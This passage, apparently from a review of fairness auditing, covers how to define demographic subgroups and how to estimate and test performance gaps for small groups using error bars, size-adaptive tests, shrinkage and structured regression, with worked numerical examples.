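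Wang and colleagues therefore apply their advice on choosing axes to granularity as well. They say teams should test several levels for training but generally evaluate at the finest one available. When a small group resembles a larger one, merging them in training can give the model more examples to learn from. Merging them in evaluation only averages their results, and an auditor can't recover the subgroup results from the combined figure. An auditor who starts with fine-grained results can still combine them later. Because estimates for small groups are noisy, the researchers suggest adding error bars and reporting the larger groups as well.

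They expect finer labels to be safer with methods that adjust only the model's decision threshold for each group. A lender might approve one group's applicants above a 60% predicted chance of repayment and another's above 55%, so that creditworthy people in both have the same chance of a loan. This requires learning only one number per group, which leaves little room for overfitting. By contrast, each label added as a separate input to the neural network that Wang and colleagues used would add 30 weights. But thresholds cannot fix a model that ranks people badly. In the hospital example, the marker is uninformative for the smaller subgroup, so no threshold can separate its sick members from its healthy ones. Group thresholds also require the lender or hospital to know each person's detailed label when it makes the decision.

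How finely groups are divided sometimes matters less than which attribute is used to divide them. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) draws on a real case in which an X-ray model worked better for one sex. Researchers had tried to fix this by balancing the training data by sex, without success. The model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as clues to disease, and these appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays.

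The team recreated this kind of problem in four datasets, including a set of X-rays where the misleading clue was a pacemaker. The pacemaker's presence or absence matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other, but in only half of the test images. Giving one sex more weight still leaves the overall match rate between 80% and 95%, so the model will still learn the false clue. Giving more weight to the images where pacemaker and diagnosis don't match removes most of the problem.

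The results followed this logic. Across the four datasets, grouping people by the attribute with the visible gap, such as sex, made overall performance worse than doing nothing in 10 of 16 experiments. Grouping by clue and diagnosis raised average accuracy for the worse-served group from 70.5% to 77.9%. Splitting groups more finely made no significant difference, but most of the splits were random and gave the model no new information, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the census experiment. Alloula and colleagues also built the false clue into the data themselves, whereas a real team usually has to guess what is causing a gap. Their results support evaluating by sex even when sex is the wrong label for training.

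### "Other" and people with more than one race

Some people won't fit the list of categories, however fine it is. Researchers usually keep "Other" as a separate group, redistribute its members among the named groups, or ignore them. Wang and colleagues compared these options in a further experiment on the California data, measuring how accurate predictions were for people in "Other". They redistributed people by giving each one the race of the person with the most similar data, and ignored people by leaving them out of training.

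Keeping "Other" separate often worked best for predicting employment. This may be because "Other" is a less mixed group than its name suggests. In the 2000 census, 97% of the people who chose it also said they were Hispanic. No option was consistently best for predicting income, where redistribution beat separation for two of the algorithms. Two other algorithms couldn't make predictions for a group that was missing from training. The redistribution method is also crude, because if similarity is based on schooling and working hours, it assigns people to racial groups partly by economic position.

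Studies still commonly leave some groups out. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) estimates how sick patients of different races must be before a hospital admits them, but it excludes "Native American" because the sample is small and "Other" because the category is too vague. This avoids publishing unreliable estimates, but readers learn nothing about either group.

Merging small groups, however, can hide differences between them. In the northern California heart study, Yan and colleagues combined multiracial patients with Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and people who had chosen "other", because each group was too small to analyse separately. The slope for the combined group was 1.14, meaning the equations underestimated its risk. A multiracial patient can't tell from this result whether the equations underestimate risk for multiracial people or only for others in the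 group.

Evaluation can count a person in more than one group, although many training algorithms require everyone to belong to exactly one. Suppose a system fails 10% of 1,000 people who identify only as Black and 20% of 100 people who identify as both Black and white. The failure rate for everyone who ticked "Black" is 10.9%, which hides the much higher rate among multiracial people. An auditor can report that figure and also list the multiracial group separately, counting the same people twice. Wang and colleagues mention another option, fuzzy sets, which let a person belong partly to several groups. If each multiracial person counts as half a member, the Black failure rate is 10.5%. Only the separate figure of 20% shows the problem, and someone has to justify the choice of half.

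### Should an algorithm find the groups?

In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes suggested that an algorithm look for segregated groups directly instead of relying on official racial categories. They wanted to counteract racial inequality, which they believe the official categories help to sustain. They focused on segregation because it is one of the main ways in which race affects people's lives.

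The algorithm would start with data on each person's appearance, social class and ancestry, and add it up by neighbourhood. It would then use principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the combination of traits that varies most, to identify what most distinguishes the neighbourhoods. Take a town with two:

| Neighbourhood | Darker skin | Parents born abroad | Rents home |
|---|---|---|---|
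| North | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| South | 10% | 15% | 20% |

Skin colour and renting differ most, so they get the largest weights, about 0.81 and 0.58. Having parents born abroad gets −0.06. Without that last term, a darker-skinned renter scores 1.39, a darker-skinned homeowner 0.81, a lighter-skinned renter 0.58 and a lighter-skinned homeowner 0. The algorithm then divides people at a cut-off, and a fairness method uses the resulting groups in place of race. Benthall and Haynes also sketched a version that uses social networks instead of neighbourhoods.

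The groups would adapt to each place and change as it did, so a developer wouldn't have to apply American categories in Brazil. But the method still needs sensitive data, and a person has to choose the cut-off, which affects the grouping. At 0.7, lighter-skinned renters are grouped with lighter-skinned homeowners, while at 0.5 they join the darker-skinned residents. Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the system. They acknowledged that its groups might not resemble recognised races, but thought that finding an unrecognised form of segregation would be useful in itself.

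Alex Hanna and three colleagues at Google replied in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*. They agreed that fairness researchers had accepted racial statistics too uncritically, and liked the focus on a specific inequality. But they called it "a grave error" to replace race with inferred categories. Race is a social invention, but people still act on it, so an audit that stops measuring it would miss the discrimination that results. Groups based on housing segregation might also make little sense in an audit of policing or hiring. And people would probably treat the new groups as races, as customers of DNA-testing companies do with genetic ancestry despite geneticists' warnings.

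These objections are strong against replacing race, but weaker against using an algorithm to look for groups that nobody thought to check. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk reviewed 73 healthcare studies in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* and warned that checking only legally protected groups can miss other people at risk. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), an algorithm found groups of chest X-rays on which a model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Sorting the images by recorded patient information had not revealed a gap that large.

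The groups in that study did not correspond well to sex, age or ethnicity, so they couldn't have replaced an audit by race. Other discovered groups are hard to interpret. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) lists some understandable groups, such as men with a high body mass index, but describes one only as "unknown" and several others only in part, such as "Males, unknown". One group consists of cases that the model marked positive. The model correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy patients in that group, but the group's definition almost guarantees a low rate, because any healthy patient marked positive is a false alarm.

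Wang and colleagues warn that an algorithm without human oversight might assign a non-binary person to a gender they don't identify with, but they are more open to regrouping guided by expert knowledge, as with "Other". Auditors sometimes have little choice but to let an algorithm form the groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examined software that flagged students for possible misuse of grants. The auditors had no data on protected characteristics, so they clustered students by information such as age, education and distance from their parents' home. Clusters like these can show that the software flags one kind of student unusually often, but auditors need other data to find out whether those students share an ethnic background.

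## What can the data of a small group show?

An auditor who evaluates a model on the finest groups available, as Wang and colleagues recommend, gets many groups, most with very few people. The auditor must then decide which measured gaps are real, and what to conclude about a group when the data are too sparse to tell.

### How fast groups multiply and shrink

Each binary axis doubles the number of subgroups, so n binary axes produce 2ⁿ. Three axes make 8 subgroups, ten make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. The number grows even faster when axes have more values. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) give a European example with three binary axes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which make 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups, not counting age.

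This figure counts only groups defined on every axis. If the auditor also wants results for broader groups, such as all Roma women, each axis gains an extra value, "any", and the total rises to 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 13 − 1 = 14,039. (The subtracted group is everybody.)

Dividing the data into more subgroups does not add people. If 10,000 people were spread evenly over 2,592 subgroups, each subgroup would have fewer than four, and real populations are far from even. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) show how quickly subgroups shrink in a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these patients, 2,689 are female, 620 of the women are over 80, and 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Combining gender, age and race or ethnicity gives 32 subgroups. Eight have fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half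 have fewer than 25.

### How uncertain is a measured rate?

Suppose a model catches each positive case in a group with probability p, which is the group's real TPR. Score a caught case as 1 and a missed one as 0. The score for one case has a variance of p(1 − p). If the group has m positive cases and they are independent, the variance of their average is m times smaller. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the real one, is the square root of that:

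SE = √(p(1 − p)/m)

Unless m is very small, about 95% of samples give a measured rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For a TPR of 0.85 and 25 positive cases, the standard error is √(0.1275/25) = 0.071, so the measurement is uncertain by about 0.14 either way. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so having a hundred times as many positive cases (2,500) reduces it to a tenth, or 0.014.

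When an auditor compares two groups, the variances of their estimates add. If one group has 25 positive cases and the other 2,500, the standard error of the gap is √(0.071² + 0.007²), or about 0.072. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small group, so collecting more data on the large one would barely reduce it.

The m in the formula is the number of positive cases, not the number of people. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make the same point about equalized odds, where the number of positive cases in the smaller group limits precision. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses Adult, a standard benchmark for predicting income from US census data, with four identity axes. The training set has 19.9 people for every subgroup audited, but only 4.9 positive cases. Everyone in a group contributes to its selection rate, so an auditor may know that rate fairly well but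 know almost nothing about the TPR.

Auditors who collect their own data can plan for this. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people needed to detect a gap between two groups:

n = (2.8 × (σ₁ + σ₂)/gap)²

The 2.8 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For the TPR, σ² is p(1 − p) divided by the share of the group that is positive. Suppose a fifth of each group is positive and the TPRs are 0.85 and 0.70. Then σ₁ is 0.80, σ₂ is 1.02, and the auditor needs about 1,160 people. If the second TPR were 0.80, the auditor would need about 9,000.

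Dividing the sample in proportion to σ works best. In the first case, that means about 510 people from the first group and 650 from the second, even if the second group makes up only 1% of the population. A random sample of 1,160 people would include about 12 members of the second group, only two or three of them positive.

### A test that adapts to the size of the group

The standard error formula is badly misleading for the smallest groups. If a group has two members and the model rejects both, the measured selection rate is 0, so p(1 − p)/m is also 0. That would mean two people are enough to know the rate exactly.

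*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Adult dataset of two girls under 18 whose race is recorded as "Other", both of whom were rejected. The usual 95% interval for the gap between their selection rate and everyone else's ran from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which is narrower than the interval for 1,522 Black people. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, gave the same result, because every resample of the two girls contains only rejected people.

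The test that Ferrara and colleagues propose therefore treats large and small groups differently:

1. Count the people accepted and rejected in the group, and the people accepted and rejected among everyone else.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, use a Wald test. Divide the gap in selection rates by its standard error, and report a disparity if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.
3. If any count is below 30, use a Bayesian Dirichlet-multinomial estimate. Begin by treating every possible division of people among the four categories as equally likely (a "flat prior"), and update this with the actual counts. Then draw many plausible divisions at random, calculate the gap in each, and keep the middle 95% of the gaps.
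4. Report a disparity if that range excludes zero.

Suppose a system rejects half of a very large population and 9 members of a group of 10. The plausible selection rates for the group run from 2% to 41%, all below the population's 50%, so the auditor reports a disparity. If the system rejects one fewer member, 8 of the 10, the range is 6% to 52%, which includes 50%, so the result is inconclusive.

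Some groups are too small to show a significant disadvantage even if the system rejects every member. Ferrara and colleagues call this boundary the resolution limit. When the system rejects a share r of a very large comparison group, a group of n people who are all rejected shows a significant disadvantage only if rⁿ⁺¹ is below 0.025. The middle column below gives the number of rejections that would be significant in a group of 10.

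| Share of everyone else rejected | Rejections needed in a group of 10 | Smallest group that can show a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 3 |
| 40% | 8 | 4 |
| 50% | 9 | 5 |
| 90% | Not possible | 35 |
| 99% | Not possible | 367 |

Discrimination is therefore hardest to detect in very selective systems, such as those that screen applicants for a popular job. If an employer rejects 99% of all applicants, rejecting all 300 applicants from one group does not by itself prove discrimination.

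The flat prior is a questionable choice for tiny groups. It treats a selection rate of 90% as being as likely as one of 10%, even if the system rejects most people. For the two girls, it gives a range from −19.0 to +48.8 points. When Ferrara and colleagues used a prior based on the training data, the range was −23.6 to +3.7 points. With so few people, the result depends more on the prior than on the data.

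The flat prior can also cause false alarms. Suppose a model misses 10% of positive cases in a very large comparison group. If a small group has only one positive case and the model misses it, the test reports a disparity, although there would be a 10% chance of that miss even if the model's miss rate were the same in both groups.

### How well does the test work?

Ferrara and colleagues tried the test on Adult and COMPAS, with groups defined by race, age, sex and their combinations. They trained a model on two-thirds of the data, audited it on the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits. For comparison, they used a simple rule that flags any gap above 10 percentage points.

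The simple rule flagged one small COMPAS group in every split, although the intervals were too wide to rule out chance. It flagged another in about half of the splits, while the new test was inconclusive every time. The rule missed a gap of under 10 points in a large Adult group, but the gap was significant under the new test. The test's result for one Adult group also changed from split to split.

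The cut-off of 30 seems safe. On Adult, the researchers counted 1,097 violations across all groups and splits with that cut-off, and nearly the same number with any cut-off from 10 to 1,000. With a cut-off of 1, which applies the Wald test to almost every group, they counted 1,159. The extra 62 probably come from using the standard error formula where it doesn't work.

These experiments can't show how often the test is right, because nobody knows which groups the models treat unfairly. Consistent results across the 20 splits don't show that the test is right either, because a test with too little data would be inconclusive in all of them. The procedure also tests each group separately at the 5% level, so an auditor who checks hundreds of groups needs to correct for false alarms.

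*Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a follow-up study, fills part of this gap using artificial data and a related test. The researchers set the TPR to 0.85 in a large reference group and 0.70 in some small groups. They detected this 15-point difference about 9% of the time in groups with 5 positive cases, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. They also flagged about 7% of groups that had no difference, so with 5 positive cases the test hardly distinguished a serious disparity from none.

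### Who has to prove what?

An auditor who finds no significant gap has not shown that a model is fair. Roy and colleagues note that the same result can occur because there is no disparity, because the auditor looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small. On a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, for example, the follow-up study found an average of 0.3 significant TPR gaps among about 31 groups. The training half of the data had just 11 positive cases per group audited, so the scarcity of significant gaps is weak evidence that the model was fair.

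The next step depends on who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two tests, which they call the optimist's and the pessimist's. Both check whether the model is good enough for every group, rather than equally good for all. Below, c is the lowest acceptable accuracy and a is a group's measured accuracy.

| Test | Presumption | What overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist's | The model is adequate for every group | a + 1.64 SE is below c for at least one group |
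| Pessimist's | The model is inadequate for some group | a − 1.64 SE is above c for every group |

(The multiplier is 1.64 instead of 1.96 because each test looks for an error in one direction only.)

Suppose a model is right about 20 of the 25 people in a group, an accuracy of 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/25) = 0.08, so the bounds are 67% and 93%. If the required accuracy is 75%, the model passes the optimist's test, because the upper bound is above 75%, but fails the pessimist's test, because the lower bound is below 75%. The choice of presumption matters most for small groups. With 2,500 people and the same accuracy, the bounds would be 78.7% and 81.3%, and the model would pass both tests.

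The choice of test also affects whether a developer wants more data. A developer who suspects that a model works badly for a group has a reason not to collect more under the optimist's test, since a small sample can rarely overturn the presumption. The pessimist's test gives a developer with a good model a reason to collect more. In the example, the model would pass this test once the sample included 173 people from the group, if its measured accuracy stayed at 80%.

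Himmelreich and colleagues tested whether the optimist's test discourages data collection. They trained models on 18 datasets, using between 10% and 100% of the data on the group that determined the result. The upper bound tended to rise as they added data, which suggests that developers would benefit from collecting it. But the researchers used the extra data to train the models as well as evaluate them, and they measured accuracy partly on people in the training data. The results therefore don't apply to a developer deciding whether to gather more test data on a finished model, where more data can only reduce the uncertainty that the test counts in the model's favor.

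The pessimist's test has the opposite problem, because no model can pass it if the groups are small enough. One dataset in the study included only one Hawaiian girl under 18, and the lower bound on accuracy for her group was about −11%. A developer could avoid this problem by defining fewer groups, but that would defeat the purpose of the audit.

The flaw in the standard error formula also affects both bounds. For six Native American men aged 25 to 45 in COMPAS, the measured accuracy was 94.4%, averaged over three models. This gives a lower bound of 79% and an impossible upper bound of 110%. If a model were right about all six, the standard error would be zero, and the pessimist's test would certify an accuracy of 100%. In that case, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that still works when accuracy is near 0% or 100%, would give a lower bound of 69%.

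Singh and colleagues suggest that outside auditors presume a model is fair and look for evidence that it isn't, while a company's own auditors might presume it is unfair and look for evidence that it is fair. Himmelreich and colleagues think the more cautious presumption, that a model is unfair, may suit riskier uses. That seems right for a medical model, because its developer can collect data more easily than its patients can. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, where there was little data on Black women, the court in effect presumed fairness.

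*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends a third verdict, "unresolved", for groups whose data can't support a conclusion. An auditor who suspects harm in such a group should turn to other evidence, such as which features the system uses, how the protected trait could influence the outcome, and the organisation's past conduct (for example, General Motors' hiring history).

### Dropping groups, merging them and showing error bars

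Many evaluators drop small groups, and some hiring rules let them. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents a toolbox for evaluating medical imaging models in which the user sets a minimum group size. When a group is missing from the results, readers may assume it had no problem. A minimum of 25 would remove nearly half of the subgroups in the diabetes data. A minimum total size is also the wrong criterion for measuring the TPR, since it would include a group of 200 people with only four positive cases. Evaluators who drop groups should at least list them with their counts.

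Merging small groups gives a more precise estimate, but it can hide even a gap that is detectable in one group alone. Suppose four groups have 25 positive cases each. The model catches 14 in one group and 23 in each of the others, compared with 85% in the rest of the population. The merged TPR is 83%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 90%, so nothing looks wrong. Taken separately, the first group has a TPR of 56% and an interval from 37% to 75%, which is clearly below 85%. (Statistical models that borrow information from related groups can improve estimates without erasing the differences.)

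Error bars are the best of the three practices because they keep every group in the report and show how uncertain each estimate is. The method used to compute them must work for small samples. Sutariya and Petersen use Wilson intervals for rates, and a special method for the AUROC in groups of 50 or fewer, where the usual one is unreliable. If a group has two people and both are rejected, the Wilson interval for its selection rate runs from 0% to 66%. The standard formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly.

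Readers can still mistake an error bar that includes zero for evidence of equal treatment. To prevent this, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends reporting the smallest gap that the audit could reliably have detected. That gap is roughly 25 percentage points when a group with 25 positive cases is compared with a large group whose TPR is 0.85. A model could miss sick patients in the small group at twice the rate it does in the large one, and the audit would probably not detect it.

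## Can data from related groups improve the estimate for a small one?

An auditor who can't collect more data on a small group may still learn something about it from other groups. If a model is right about 80% of people overall, and nearly every large group is within a few points of that, an accuracy of 60% among 25 people is probably due partly to chance. Shrinkage applies this reasoning by moving a noisy estimate for a small group towards a value based on larger or related groups.

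### Why a biased estimate can be more accurate

Statisticians often judge an estimate by its mean squared error, which is its average squared distance from the true value over many possible samples. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

A small group's raw rate is correct on average, so it has no bias, but it changes a lot from sample to sample, so it has a high variance. The overall rate has very little variance, but it is biased for any group that differs from the average. A weighted average of the two can have a smaller error than either.

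Empirical Bayes, a common form of shrinkage, sets the weights by comparing how much groups really differ (the between-group variance, τ²) with how much chance affects one group's raw rate (the sampling variance, s², which is the standard error squared). Herlihy and colleagues give the formula, in which μ is the overall rate and Z is the group's raw rate:

estimate = μ + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (Z − μ)

Suppose a model's overall accuracy is 0.80 and the between-group variance is 0.0016, so a group's real accuracy typically differs from 0.80 by 0.04. The model is right about 15 of the 25 people in one group, a raw rate of 0.60. The sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/25 = 0.0064. The group's own rate therefore gets a weight of 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.0064) = 0.2, the overall accuracy gets the remaining 0.8, and the estimate is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.76.

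The result is the same as if the auditor had added 100 imaginary people to the group, with the model right about 80 of them: (15 + 80)/125 = 0.76. The imaginary people matter less as the group grows. These are the estimates for groups of different sizes with a raw rate of 0.60:

| People in the group | Weight on the group's own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.70 |
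| 400 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 2,500 | 96% | 0.61 |

If the real accuracy for the group of 25 is 76%, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 8.5 points for the raw rate and 3.6 for the shrunken one. If the real accuracy is 60%, the typical errors are about 10 and 16 points, so shrinkage makes the estimate worse. Shrinkage reduces the typical error whenever the group's real accuracy is between about 69% and 88%. If real accuracies follow a bell curve with the variance assumed above, about 97% of groups are in that range.

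The auditor has to estimate the between-group variance, usually by measuring how much the raw rates vary and subtracting the variation expected from chance alone. If chance could explain all the variation, the estimated between-group variance is zero and every group gets the same estimated rate.

The James-Stein estimator, published in 1961, is an older form of shrinkage. The version that Herlihy and colleagues tested moves every group's rate the same proportion of the way towards the average. If that proportion is one half and the average is 80%, groups of 25 and 2,500 with raw rates of 60% both get an estimate of 70%, even though the larger group's rate needs little correction. The mathematical argument for the estimator is about total error across all groups, and the estimate for any one group can still get worse.

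### Structured regression

Pulling every group towards the overall rate ignores what the auditor knows about similar groups. If a model does badly on women and on people over 80, a low score for women over 80 is less surprising. Suppose these two patterns predict 70% accuracy for the group of 25. Pulling its raw rate towards 70% instead of the overall rate of 80%, with the same weights, gives an estimate of 68% instead of 76%.

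Herlihy and colleagues' method, structured regression, learns such patterns from the data:

1. Calculate each group's raw rate and its sampling variance. Small groups give unreliable variances, so average the variance per person across all groups and divide it by each group's size.
2. Describe each group with yes-or-no features for every attribute value (such as "Hispanic" or "female") and for every full combination (such as "Hispanic women over 80"). Optionally, add other facts about the group, such as its average number of earlier hospital stays.
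3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the raw rates from these features. Use a weighted lasso, which chooses coefficients to minimise the sum of (prediction − raw rate)²/(sampling variance) over all groups, plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.
4. Choose λ by cross-validation. Split the data into ten parts, fit the regression on nine, see how well it predicts the tenth, and repeat this for different parts and values of λ.

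Dividing by the sampling variance makes the regression fit large groups more closely than small ones. The penalty λ shrinks the coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. Without a penalty, the features for full combinations would let the regression reproduce every raw rate, while a very large penalty would give every group the same estimate. With a moderate penalty, a combination keeps its own coefficient only if its results differ enough from what its separate attributes predict.

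Suppose a regression estimates how often a hospital's software refers patients for extra care. It starts from a baseline of 18%, adds 7 percentage points for people over 80, adds 1 for women and subtracts 3 for Hispanic patients. If the coefficient for the full combination is zero, the estimate for Hispanic women over 80 is 23%, even if the sample contains only six of them.

Ordinary confidence intervals account for variance but not bias, so they would be too narrow for these estimates. Herlihy and colleagues therefore use the lasso only to select features, then fit a second regression that penalises just the features the lasso dropped. They repeat this on many resamples of the data to see how much the estimates vary.

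They tested the method on diabetes patients' records from 130 US hospitals. They trained a model on a quarter of the data to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They then imagined hospitals would refer the 20% of patients with the highest scores for extra care. They treated the remaining 73,988 admissions as the truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 from them. In each sample, they estimated six performance metrics for the 32 combinations of race, age and gender.

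Structured regression, empirical Bayes and James-Stein were all much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for small groups. Structured regression tended to do best on groups of 25 or fewer, and empirical Bayes was slightly better on larger ones. Structured regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. An auditor would need about 56% more data to narrow the standard intervals by 20%.

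This is a useful gain, but the experiment is a weak test of whether estimates still show unusual harms after shrinkage. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation between groups for three of the six metrics, including the false negative rate, and any method that pulls group estimates together will look good when the groups hardly differ.

### Does the harm exceed what each axis predicts?

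Structured regression can also help an auditor examine whether a subgroup's disadvantage is just the sum of those on its separate axes. Suppose a system's error rate is 10% for white men, 14% for white women and 16% for Black men. Adding the two gaps to the white male rate, as with the *Gender Shades* results, gives a predicted rate of 10 + 4 + 6 = 20% for Black women. If their measured rate is 29%, the extra 9 points are an interaction, meaning an effect specific to the combination.

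Herlihy and colleagues use a goodness-of-fit test to check for interactions between attributes. They fit one regression that includes only the separate attributes and another that also includes their combinations. The p-value is the probability that the combination terms would improve the fit at least as much as they did if there were no interaction.

They applied the test to 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white speakers, which systems from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple had transcribed. The metric was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Black men had the highest error rate, followed by Black women, white men and white women.

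When the researchers treated every recording as independent, they found a significant interaction between race and gender (p below 0.001). But recordings of the same person tend to have similar error rates, so 4,282 recordings contain much less information than recordings of 4,282 different people would. When they averaged each speaker's results first, race and gender each still mattered, but they no longer found evidence of an interaction. They accepted this more cautious result but noted that an interaction might still exist.

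A high p-value is not evidence of equality, whether for a single gap or an interaction, and an interaction takes even more data to detect. An interaction is the difference between two gaps, such as the gap between Black women and Black men minus the gap between white women and white men, so its estimate combines the uncertainty of four rates. If each subgroup has 25 people and an error rate near 20%, each rate has a standard error of 8 points, and the interaction has a standard error of √4 × 8 = 16 points. The estimated interaction would have to be about 31 points to be significant, and the real one would have to be about 45 points for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the diabetes data, the p-value for differences in the false negative rate by race, age and gender was 0.473, but the confidence intervals were so wide that the researchers attributed the result to the sample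 size and did not conclude that the groups were equal.

A low p-value can also be misleading. Herlihy and colleagues tried the test on artificial outcomes whose causes they knew. It correctly detected an interaction that affected only white middle-aged patients (p = 0.002) and correctly found no significant interaction when age and race acted separately (p = 0.089). But when the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses, the test still reported a highly significant interaction between age and race. Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. In the example above, women's error rate is 1.4 times men's and Black men's is 1.6 times white men's, so multiplying instead of adding predicts 22.4% for Black women. A measured rate of 22.4% would be an interaction on the additive scale but not on the multiplicative scale.

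A group can be harmed even when there is no interaction. If the rate for Black women is exactly the additive 20%, it is still twice the rate for white men.

### Other ways to borrow information

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, use a hierarchical logistic regression that predicts each group's log-odds of an outcome by adding up the effects of traits such as race and gender, then allows the group to deviate from this prediction. The model estimates from the data how large these deviations usually are, so a small group's estimate stays near the prediction unless its results are extreme. The flat prior in Ferrara and colleagues' test doesn't pull estimates toward such a prediction, because it uses no pattern from related groups.

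Foulds and colleagues tested their models on scarce data by estimating the largest ratio between any two groups' outcome rates from 1% of the Adult and COMPAS datasets, then comparing the results with estimates from all of the data. On Adult, the estimate from raw rates was off by a factor of about 8, compared with 1.4 for the hierarchical model. On COMPAS, the factors were 1.7 and 1.5. A simpler Bayesian regression that allows no deviations did better than the hierarchical model on COMPAS (1.2) but worse on Adult (1.8). Borrowing data from related groups improved the estimates on both datasets, but the best amount of borrowing depended on the dataset.

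In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) use the scores a model gives people, which contain more information than its yes-or-no decisions. If the threshold is 50%, a sick patient with a score of 49% and another with a score of 1% both count as missed, although the first was much closer to being detected. The researchers use patterns shared across groups to describe how scores are distributed among sick and healthy people in each group. They then simulate many scores for each group and calculate the metrics from those.

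In their tests, this was usually more accurate than raw rates for small groups. But a version that left out real interactions was much less accurate than the raw rates at estimating the AUROC. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend checking how well the method predicts scores that weren't used to fit it, and using the raw rates for any group where it does badly. In their diabetes experiment, Herlihy and colleagues found the method less accurate than the other forms of shrinkage, with intervals that were too narrow. It also can't evaluate systems that don't produce such scores, like the speech recognisers.

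Health researchers have their own version, called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy). Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, demonstrate it on simulated blood-sugar readings for 33,000 people in 384 groups, which combine sex, race, education, income and age. The method fits two models:

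- The first gives each group its own deviation from the overall average and shrinks it with essentially the empirical Bayes formula. Raw group averages ran from 23.5 to 53.8 units, and the shrunken ones from 34.2 to 48.1.
- The second adds separate effects for sex, race and the other traits. Whatever deviation a group has left is its interaction effect.

Comparing the between-group variance in the two models shows how much of the inequality the separate traits explain. In *Socioeconomic differences in body mass index in Spain*, the variance fell from 2.55 to 0.35, so the separate traits explained 86% of it and interactions explained 14%. An auditor could run the same analysis on an AI system's errors.

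Auditors can also use data from people whose outcomes they don't know. Miller and colleagues describe earlier work by Ji, Smyth and Steyvers that uses such unlabelled data to make subgroup estimates more precise. Suppose a hospital has test results for only 25 members of a group but a model's scores for another 1,000. The model gives 200 of them an 80% chance of disease and the other 800 a 5% chance. If these scores are calibrated, about 160 of the first set and 40 of the second have the disease, so a threshold between the two scores gives a true positive rate of 160 out of 200, or 80%. But if the real risk in the second set is 10%, about 80 of them have the disease and the rate is only 67%. The method therefore depends on whether auditors can detect such errors using the 25 labelled patients and data from other groups.

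### Generating artificial people

van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, train a generative model on the real test data, use it to produce many artificial members of a small group, and evaluate the AI system on those. The generator has no new information about the group, but it can apply patterns from the whole dataset, so this is another form of borrowing. For groups defined by two traits, the average error was 41% lower than with the real test data alone (11.90 compared with 20.29). The researchers also train several generators and use the disagreement between them to calculate intervals. They warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real examples, which is when an auditor most needs help.

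*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) gives further reasons for caution. It compares a classifier's performance on 16,761 real image slices and the same number of generated ones. The AUROC was nearly identical (0.9996 on the real images and 0.9985 on the generated ones), but accuracy was 99.6% on the real images and 98.7% on the generated ones, so the apparent error rate roughly tripled, from 0.4% to 1.3%. These figures are for the whole test population, and the study found that the reliability of subgroup results depended on the subgroup's size.

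Adding artificial people to a dataset also doesn't make an estimate more certain the way recruiting real ones would. If a generator had data on only ten real members of a group, the 10,000 artificial members it produces will mostly repeat its errors. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes research in which analysts who treated synthetic data as real got biased results and badly misleading confidence intervals. The review adds that generators overfit underrepresented groups more often, which exposes people in those groups to privacy attacks. One practitioner interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) struggled to tell whether generated data accurately reflected underrepresented groups.

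### Can pooling hide the harm?

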